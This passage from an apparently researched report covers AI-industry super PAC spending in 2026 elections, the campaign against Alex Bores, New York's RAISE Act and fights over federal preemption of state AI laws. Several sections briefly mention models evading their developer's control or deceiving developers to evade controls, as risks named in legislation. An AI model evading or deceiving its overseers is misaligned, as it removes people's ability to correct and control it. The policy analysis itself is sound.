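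Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, which is part of the network, told the publication in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and Moffatt. A Leading the Future spokesman denied that the network or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

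Leamer may have been using the company's name loosely for Brockman's money, since he also said that Leading the Future funds his group. Outsiders cannot check, because Build American AI does not publish its donors. Both sides agree that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice when the network was being set up. OpenAI says he is not currently involved.

Transformer also noticed that the network's positions had moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. OpenAI endorsed a relatively strong AI safety bill in Illinois, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterward, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. This could reflect influence, or both organizations may have been adjusting to the same public mood.

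OpenAI's staff do not all share Brockman's politics. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that favors stricter rules.

### Meta and the state races

Meta has directed its super PAC money at state elections. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an anonymous online tracker, records a $1.37 million gift in February to Forge the Future, a Texas super PAC. The federal totals above leave out most such money because committees that work only in state races generally report to state agencies.

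Jenkins notes that states have led on AI regulation over the past three years. A company that wants to avoid new rules therefore has good reason to care who sits in a state legislature. State legislative races also tend to be cheap, so $1 million can buy a larger share of the advertising than it could in a U.S. Senate race.

Both main networks have also entered state politics. Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Public First supported Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee who had opposed an effort in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws.

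### Ads that leave out AI

Neither network talks much about AI in the ads it runs for candidates. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention it. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's super PACs also ran ads that supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

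NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* describes the same pattern in the first primaries. Think Big's ads for two former Illinois representatives, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, praised their votes for the 2010 Affordable Care Act. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, whose district was arguing over a proposed data center. The ad presented her as a fighter on immigration raids and holding Trump accountable, and did not mention the data center.

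Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that worries about living costs and corruption are inseparable from AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the debate over AI was still at an early stage. The simplest explanation is that both groups, like Fairshake, use whatever message works best in a given primary.

There are exceptions. Think Big's first ad against Bores claimed that his AI safety bill would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe", as quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Public First has run ads on scams and on protecting state laws.

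Data on ad spending helps only a little. The Texas Tribune (2026) cites an estimate by the tracking firm AdImpact that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing its ad for Gober, which mentioned technology only in the line about defeating China. That figure measures how much voters saw the ad, but it is little help in judging what they learned from it. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts 164 political ads that campaigns and groups made or enhanced with AI tools, whatever their subject, so its $80 million figure doesn't measure how often ads mention AI's risks.

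The ads are mostly not about AI, so candidates have to learn what the funders want in other ways. Hunt said that Leading the Future uses a questionnaire and reviews candidates' public statements and records. A candidate who knows this has a reason to be careful when speaking about AI, even if no ad ever mentions it.

### The harms each network mentions

The networks say more about AI in endorsements, press releases and paid posts on social media. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* quotes Vlasto promising a national framework that "creates jobs for American workers, wins the race against China" and protects "kids, users and communities". Stewart, speaking for Public First, listed protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology away from adversaries like China.

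Build American AI's paid influencers focused on China. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints parts of Taylor Lorenz's WIRED investigation. A marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, and sought out women who posted about family and lifestyle to left-leaning audiences. A sample script warned that if China won the AI race, it could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. Two influencers labeled their posts as ads without saying who had paid for them.

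The script mentions children and jobs, which are common concerns about AI itself, but attributes the danger to China. A legislator who adopted it would sound worried about families and workers while arguing for faster development.

These are the harms that appear in the messages quoted in the reports above and in the groups' own statements:

| Harm | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network |
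|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Not mentioned | Calls for regulation of high risks; its donor Anthropic warns of threats to hospitals and the energy grid |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Labor displacement | Jobs lost to regulation or to China | The need to defend workers as AI spreads |
| Harm to children | Safety of kids, in endorsements; children's data going to China, in scripts | Protecting children |
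| Deepfakes and scams | Not mentioned | Ads about scams |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Energy use and data centers | Support for candidates who favor data centers | Absent from the ad for Foushee |
| Losing to China | Prominent from the launch onward | Keeping advanced technology, including chips, from China |

The entry on high risks comes from Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), which lists Public First Action's priorities. The table covers a small sample of messages, so a harm marked as not mentioned may well appear in messages outside it.

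Even so, the safety side's messages notably omit loss of control. In its July statement, Anthropic asks for government power to block models that pose "a serious risk of catastrophic harm", but it uses hackers as its example and does not describe AI systems escaping human control. If legislators take their list of dangers from either network, they will probably talk about children, jobs and China. They might have done so anyway, because these subjects were popular with voters before the networks existed. Legislators' wording would be better evidence of the networks' influence than their choice of subject, particularly if members who had not used a term such as "patchwork" before started using it in speeches.

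Leading the Future has also endorsed politicians who talk about AI's harms. Axios noted that the three Democrats it endorsed, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, had all said that AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. The one candidate the network attacked had sponsored a law imposing duties on the largest AI companies. This suggests that legislators risk more by proposing strict rules than by naming a harm, although one target is weak evidence.

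### Motives and disclosure on both sides

Leading the Future says it wants one national framework and does not oppose regulation as such. It is trying to build public support for AI as well as win elections. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reports that the group believes wider use of AI will counter "AI-doomer" sentiment, and that it released a poll in which 52% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. CNBC found that both networks support some guardrails and agree on protecting children online. They differ most on whether federal law should override state laws, though Carson accepts that it could if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

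Public First presents itself largely as protection against the other side's money. Carson has said that candidates need not fear the "Death Star", and promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". In the spending model above, such a promise matters most to the first legislators who speak up, because they face the greatest risk of attack. But legislators have to believe it. The two networks together spent $21.3 million in the Bores race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and the candidate Public First defended lost.

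*AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC*, by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, accuses Leading the Future of spending "to kill regulatory safeguards for AI". Other critics object to its methods. *The Influence Machine* describes how Tyler Johnston of Model Republic investigated The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner, and traced it to political consultants connected to the network. Software flagged 69% of the articles as entirely machine-generated, though such software makes mistakes. An "AI interviewer" on the site sent requests under fake bylines, including one to a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode. Transformer reported that Build American AI had admitted that one of its vendors ran anonymous accounts on X.

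These methods could affect legislators without frightening them. A staff member who reads invented news stories and anonymous posts may conclude that the public is less worried about AI than it really is. Nobody has measured whether that happened.

Disclosure is a problem for both networks. Leading the Future's super PACs had spent about $13 million when Birnbaum (2026) reported the FEC complaint about their payments to newly formed companies. By late October, more than $30 million had passed through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny. Public First instead hides who gave the money. *The Influence Machine* points out that a group whose first policy priority is "Accountability and Transparency" had moved at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors into its super PACs. Voters can't find out who paid for most of the ads defending Bores, though they can find out that Andreessen paid for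 attacks on him.

Citation Needed notes that critics also say Public First serves Anthropic's business. Public First called the results of the November election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), although its largest known donor is part of that industry. Some of what Anthropic asks for would plainly help it. Tighter controls on chip exports would slow its Chinese competitors, and so would a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A large company might also be able to afford compulsory testing more easily than a small rival.

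Campaign Legal Center argues that a handful of donors on both sides are drowning out everyone else. But a donor's interest in a policy doesn't make the policy wrong, and some of Anthropic's proposals would hurt its own business. The company wants governments to be able to fine AI companies and to slow or block the release of dangerous models, including its own. Public First's ad for Foushee didn't mention that proposal.

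## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored one of the country's first AI safety laws in 2025 and ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future chose him as its first target, its super PAC Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, and he narrowly lost the primary. His case is the closest to a direct test of a spending threat, because he had written particular AI dangers into a bill before anyone threatened him and kept talking about AI for seven months afterward. The test is complicated because other super PACs spent more than twice as much to help him, and the candidate who beat him had co-sponsored the same law.

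### What the RAISE Act required

Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, turned to AI in 2024, when he saw little prospect that Washington would write the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. He told Politico Magazine, in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), that he wanted to avoid a repeat of tobacco companies publicly denying that their products caused cancer when they knew otherwise. He and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the legislature by wide margins in June 2025.

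The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on the computing needed to train the most powerful models. Its central term, "critical harm", meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The first is catastrophic misuse. The second overlaps with loss of control, though a person might also release such a system on purpose.

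Companies had to write a safety plan, publish it with some redactions, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The tests had to assess whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user. A company could not release a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act did not cover children, jobs, discrimination, deepfakes or electricity.

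Bores had revised the bill repeatedly after talking to people in the industry, and some of his allies thought he was too trusting. He dropped a requirement for outside safety audits because the industry refused to accept it, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

### How Hochul weakened the duties and kept the dangers

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole act with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, a weaker California law. She signed the act on December 19, 2025, after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it in 2026. The sponsors won back a few provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the compromise. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), Hochul signed the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An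 Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction; serious crimes by AI acting alone | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by AI acting without oversight; a model evading the control of its developer or user |
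| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed, but the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on training | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewrite made the duties much lighter, but it lists more dangers and is more explicit about loss of control. The original act treated evading control as something to test for, while the amended act counts it as a catastrophic risk in its own right and requires companies to report deaths or injuries from loss of control. Counting only the risks in New York's laws would therefore make the legislature look bolder, even though it gave up its power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

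Leading the Future probably played only a small part in Governor Hochul's changes to the act. Think Big ran its first ad against Bores in December, while she was deciding what to do, and spent nearly $120,000 on it. Lobbying is the likelier reason for the changes. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, says they succeeded despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies. Leading the Future had argued that the act would help China, and City & State points out that the new revenue threshold tends to leave out Chinese developers because they have lower revenue.

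### The announcement and the ads

Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement from New York's safely Democratic 12th District in September 2025, and Bores entered the race in October. Leading the Future had said at its launch that it would start in New York and three other states where legislators were writing AI rules. In November it announced it would try to defeat Bores. Its leaders, Vlasto and Moffatt, told TechCrunch that he had advanced "ideological and politically motivated legislation" and that such bills threatened competitiveness and national security.

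According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was not close to being a frontrunner at the time. Bores admitted that the announcement rattled him at first, but he soon used it in his campaign and said he was forwarding the group's threats to his constituents.

Think Big's first ad attacked the RAISE Act and linked Bores to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members believe that AI threatens human existence. It showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of the movement who had been convicted of fraud, in prison. "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto told Politico Magazine. Think Big asked in the ad whether Bores and Bankman-Fried should be shaping "AI safety for our kids". Vlasto said he wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem. The ad therefore presented children's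 safety as a reasonable concern while using Bores's alleged ties to people who fear an AI catastrophe to discredit him. Legislators who watched it might have decided that talking about chatbots was politically safer than talking about bioweapons.

The second ad, in January, was about immigration enforcement. Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, and Think Big said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal agency then carrying out immigration raids across the country. Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had quit because he objected to it. He sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter, but the group didn't back down. It had already reported spending $326,000 on the ad, according to City & State (2026). Leading the Future's backers included Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder.

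Vlasto said that Palantir would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that his group runs whatever campaign is most effective. He did not claim that Palantir was the reason for the campaign. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which supports stricter rules, thinks the two ads worked together, with the first showing politicians what had offended the group and the second showing how much the group could hurt them.

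### Adding up the money

Most of the spending came late. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from mid-February listed $1.22 million spent against Bores that year. Public First's network first responded a few days later with a $450,000 purchase, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By early June, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* showed $4.17 million spent against Bores and $5.5 million for him. Think Big then nearly doubled its total in the last three weeks, to $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which compiles FEC filings.

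Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent even later. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, put its spending for Bores at $3.9 million. Public First appears to have finished at about $13 million, based on the two networks' combined total minus Think Big's spending, which would mean roughly $9 million went out in the final two weeks.

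Other groups also supported Bores. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, started the super PAC You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million. An Anthropic employee gave $290,000 of the $402,510 that another group had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026). Technology-funded super PACs spent a total of $19.4 million supporting Bores, more than his own campaign spent, according to Nguyen's *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (2026). AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives a slightly lower total.

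The published totals differ mainly because they count different groups:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | Bores | Spending against him, with no breakdown |
| $8.16 million | Transformer | Think Big's reported spending against him |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Both main networks, for and against |
| $27.4 million to $27.8 million | AInauten, Nguyen | The above, plus the other technology-funded super PACs that supported him |
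| More than $29 million | WYSU | AI and technology groups, for and against |

Bores wrote in June that Leading the Future had promised in December to spend at least $10 million, and on election night he said it had spent more than that. FEC filings show $8.16 million. The network's nonprofit could have paid for messages that do not appear in FEC reports, but Bores did not identify any, so the filings give the better figure for what the group spent to defeat him.

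### Who said "make an example"

A week before the primary, Bores (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, an essay for The Nation, that Leading the Future's founders "said publicly that they want to 'make an example'" of him. He did not say when or where. Vlasto does not use the phrase in his interviews with Politico Magazine or Weigel, and instead described his aims as showing that Bores's policy was out of line with what serious people wanted. Unless the original remark is found, the phrase is best attributed to Bores.

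The founders did say something close to this. When the group announced its campaign against Bores, it promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who played political games with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. That was a warning to other politicians, and Kovacevich, of the industry group Chamber of Progress, read it similarly. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Public First was also sending a signal, that it would support anyone who led a push for regulation.

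There is therefore good evidence that Leading the Future intended to deter other legislators, although the best-known statement of that intention comes from Bores, its target.

### Did voters reject the issue or the candidate?

Micah Lasher won the June 23 primary with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and Jack Schlossberg finished a distant third. Lasher, another state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not. About 74% of voters chose a candidate who had backed the act, so the result is hard to read as a rejection of AI regulation, although many of those voters probably had other reasons for their choice. Nguyen recounts that residents The New Yorker talked to before the vote were just as concerned about living costs, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as about AI.

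Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler and for the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nadler and Hochul endorsed him, and Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. If all of that money was spent, it and Think Big's $8 million in attacks came to about $18 million, close to the $19.4 million that the technology-funded groups spent on Bores's side. Attributing Bores's defeat to AI money would require explaining why Think Big's attacks had more effect than the much larger spending in his support.

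The opposite claim, that the attacks made Bores a contender, has more support but isn't proven. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher and so had less reason to flatter Bores, told Politico that he had sometimes "wondered if the anti-Bores group was in cahoots with him" (*AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Representative Pat Ryan, the first sitting member of New York's congressional delegation to endorse Bores, did so partly because of the AI debate. Our Revolution, a progressive group founded by Senator Bernie Sanders, supported him despite disagreeing with him about military funding for Israel.

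The polls do not show how much of this was backlash. In March each network gave Transformer a poll for *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and each poll indicated that the network's own ads were working. In mid-May internal polls from a rival campaign and a pro-Bores super PAC showed Bores narrowly ahead, while an Emerson College poll from about the same time showed him nearly tied with Lasher. Almost no public polling followed. The AI groups spent about two-thirds of their money after the start of June, so no public poll measured the effect of most of it.

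Backlash and counter-spending are also hard to separate here. The press attention started in November, three months before Public First's first purchase, which suggests that the threat alone raised Bores's profile. But in the last quarter of 2025 he also received about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI companies. Vlasto argued that these donors and Anthropic had backed Bores from the beginning and would have supported him anyway. Some of them probably would have, since his law already appealed to them.

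Bores's opponents used the support against him. Schlossberg said in a debate that Bores was "in the pocket of big tech", and Lasher said he could handle AI regulation better because no big AI company was backing him, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. Vlasto similarly told The Verge (2026) that Bores was "bought and sold". Bores answered that his record was clear. Some of the support was also covert. Politico New York found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in his favor, along with evidence connecting them to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Because the district was suspicious of technology billionaires, the $19 million from technology donors may have cancelled part of the benefit Bores got from having such billionaires as opponents.

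### Which harms Bores talked about

The attacks did not make Bores talk less about AI. He had not planned to build his campaign around it, and in May he still said he hadn't entered the race to make a point about "AI and just AI". But he accepted the fight, and by June AI regulation was central to his ads, social media posts and interviews.

The harms he emphasized were different from those in his law. When he and Gounardes announced the signing in December, they warned about AI helping to create bioweapons and committing automated crimes. As a candidate, he mostly mentioned more familiar problems:

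- In November 2025 he told Weigel that he would stand in the way of the industry's control over workers, children and the environment.
- In early 2026 he told NOTUS about the workforce, education, utility bills and the climate.
- In his June essay he asked whether the public would have a say in how AI affects "our kids' brains, our jobs, or our environment". He described the RAISE Act as making companies disclose their safety plans and report serious misuse, but did not mention weapons or systems that escape control.
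- On the eve of the primary he gave the example of a child whose obsession with a chatbot harms the child's mental health.

These are a handful of statements, and Bores may well have discussed catastrophic risk at campaign events. He still wanted federal rules on safety testing, which address that risk. But on this evidence, he named catastrophic risk less prominently as a candidate than he had as a legislator.

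Fear of the "doomer" label could explain the change. Vlasto was already tying Bores to effective altruism in November, and Bores had a reason to avoid sounding like the man in the ad. The timing supports this only weakly, because Bores had been a candidate for about a month when the group named him, so there is little earlier campaign speech to compare.

Lasher is a better comparison. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". Bores had chosen the same subjects, but nobody had spent millions of dollars calling Lasher a doomer. Both men were probably responding to what Manhattan Democrats already cared about. If so, voters' concerns influenced which harms Bores named more than the attacks did. The one prominent reference to an "existential threat" came from Joseph Geevarghese, the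 director of Our Revolution, who was not a candidate.

### What other politicians learned

While the campaign was under way, Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in regular contact with about 20 others working on technology, told Politico Magazine that they were watching the race and were "all pretty nervous". She also said that the pressure had made them want to help each other. She did not mention anyone dropping a bill or softening a speech. Bores went further in his essay, claiming that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI. If true, that would be strong evidence that the party was controlling its candidates' message, but he named neither the leaders nor the candidates. He also had an interest in making the threat seem large, since his campaign depended on voters wanting to defy it.

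Leading the Future's election-night statement didn't celebrate the result or name Bores, and it endorsed "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another similar negative campaign. Transformer's list of Think Big's spending, updated on December 1, still shows Bores as the only candidate the super PAC opposed. These signs of restraint weaken the threat to other legislators.

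Calvin concluded that the group was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race but no longer frightened anyone much by the end. Carson, of Public First, called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because it had shown how much money the safety side could raise. Both men work for that side. Kovacevich was unimpressed: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He thought Public First had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, which it could not do after the loss.

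Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher's moratorium on data centers could hurt the industry more. If Ball is right, the attack failed as selection, since it helped replace one advocate of regulation with another whom the industry may like less. It could still have worked as deterrence if other legislators paid more attention to Bores's loss than to who won. Bores argued the reverse in an election-night statement quoted by WYSU, saying that the industry had "learned just how ready people are to push back".

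Neither interpretation requires legislators to think that AI decided the race. A cautious state legislator could conclude from Lasher's case that supporting a strict AI bill is safe as long as someone else leads it. Kovacevich described Leading the Future's rule as a warning to anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input. But Bores had sought that input and given up provisions because of it, so cooperation didn't protect him. He differed from Lasher in his prominence as the law's author, which gives legislators a reason to leave the drafting to others even if they remain willing to talk.

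### Scott Wiener, whom Think Big left alone

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have been an obvious target if writing a strict AI law were enough to attract an attack. He wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and Hochul later used as her model. Rogelberg traces the AI companies' involvement in elections to the fight over SB 1047. California was among the states where Leading the Future planned to start, and Wiener ran for Congress in 2026.

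Think Big spent nothing for or against him, according to its filings through December 1. Public First had limited money left for candidates like him. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) puts that group's total spending at $18.5 million. About $13 million of Public First's money went to Bores, which left roughly $5 million for all the other Democrats it supported.

Leading the Future may have spared Wiener because the industry found his second law, SB 53, acceptable. City & State reported that California's legislature changed the bill significantly at the request of AI developers, while the version of the RAISE Act that Bores first passed would have banned the release of dangerous models. The group's chances of winning may have mattered as much. Wiener was far better known than Bores, who was one of about eight candidates for an open seat in a district full of journalists. A person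 familiar with AI groups' spending told Politico Magazine that the appeal of such a race was to "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

Wiener had done more than almost any other state legislator to put catastrophic AI risk into law, and Think Big did not punish him for it. The choice weakens the threat to well-known legislators, who could reasonably conclude that the group avoids fights it might lose. Wiener's case is much less reassuring for newer legislators, who would look more like Bores to the people choosing targets.

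## The fight in Congress over overriding state AI laws

Congress could override the AI laws that Bores and Wiener wrote. Leading the Future's main demand is a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS (2026) describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI rules. Since 2025, the drafters of each preemption proposal have had to decide which harms states could still regulate. Their exemptions are a useful record of the harms they thought it too risky to stop states from regulating.

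### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules keep most provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had voted for the House bill without knowing about the moratorium, and objected that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

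Other opponents talked about more familiar harms. To win votes, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version of the moratorium. It spared state laws on child safety, deceptive business practices and the unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. Tennessee, which has a large music industry, had passed a law protecting voices in 2024. Blackburn dropped the deal about a day later, saying it could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

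Leading the Future launched eight weeks after that vote, so fear of its money cannot explain why senators offered exemptions for children, creators and fraud. Technology companies were already lobbying, and senators had seen Fairshake's campaign against Sherrod Brown, but no large fund had yet announced that it would campaign against legislators over AI.

State law at the time also helps explain why nobody proposed an exemption for catastrophic risk. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI bills in the 50 states that year, and reported new laws in Rhode Island, Connecticut and Pennsylvania on sexual deepfakes, political deepfakes or deepfake fraud. No state had a law in force on catastrophic risk from advanced models. Hochul had not signed the RAISE Act, and Wiener did not publish his proposals for SB 53 until that July. The Carnegie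 Endowment (2025) describes three state bills on catastrophic risk, all built around transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. An exemption for catastrophic risk would have protected only bills, while the exemptions for children and creators protected laws that attorneys general could already enforce.

### The second failure and the executive order

Preemption came back to Congress in September 2025, when a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on it. The committee's published record includes a letter from a civil rights coalition and a statement from an AI company, Bria, titled "Don't Ban State AI Laws". In November, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Quinlan, 2025). President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal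 Standard" in place of a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes (quoted in WLF, 2026).

Leading the Future also used the word "patchwork" at its launch, but business groups had used it for years in disputes over state privacy laws, so someone's use of the word is little evidence of where they got the argument.

Members who opposed the plan wrote to the leaders of both chambers in late November. In the letter, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), they rejected both the defense bill language and a possible executive order that would coerce states by threatening their federal funding. Republican leaders left the language out of the bill. NOTUS attributes both of the year's failures to bipartisan opposition. Leading the Future had announced its budget and its first target by then, but the group could not produce a majority. The outcome is a weak test of the threat because the group had just begun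 to advertise and the leaders never made members vote on the language.

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would preserve state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. It did not extend that protection to laws about jobs or to laws on catastrophic risk, although one such law, SB 53, had already been enacted.

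Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But the administration can still sue, and lawsuits may have helped push Colorado to rewrite its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025 under pressure from businesses, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the rewrite.

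Discrimination has fared worse than the other harms on legislators' lists. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, asked the agency to revise the statement, warning that it could discourage companies from preventing discrimination (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Lawler Urge FTC to Protect Anti-Discrimination Safeguards in AI*, 2026).

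### The proposals of 2026

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), Rep. Gottheimer credited the administration with steps on child safety and energy costs. He objected that, "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators", the plan broadly blocked state laws and lacked protections concerning the safety of AI models and agents.

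Weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) attributes a remarkable change in the AI debate to that announcement. Bullock writes that the administration had spent the previous months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mostly by trying to override state safety laws.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal safety rules for the most advanced models in return for a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that state laws on companion chatbots would survive, because the ban exempted generally applicable laws and did not cover AI after release. State laws on frontier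 developers could be overridden. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's definition of a safety incident was broader than state law in one respect and narrower in another. It did not require that anyone had been hurt, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported objections to the draft from industry, labor and civil society. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), state legislators wrote to Congress about their duty to protect "children, workers, artists and creators, families, and consumers". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, his group's own concerns, but still opposed it.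 In a story republished by ArcaMax, he argued that state laws do far more for "child safety and consumer protections". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

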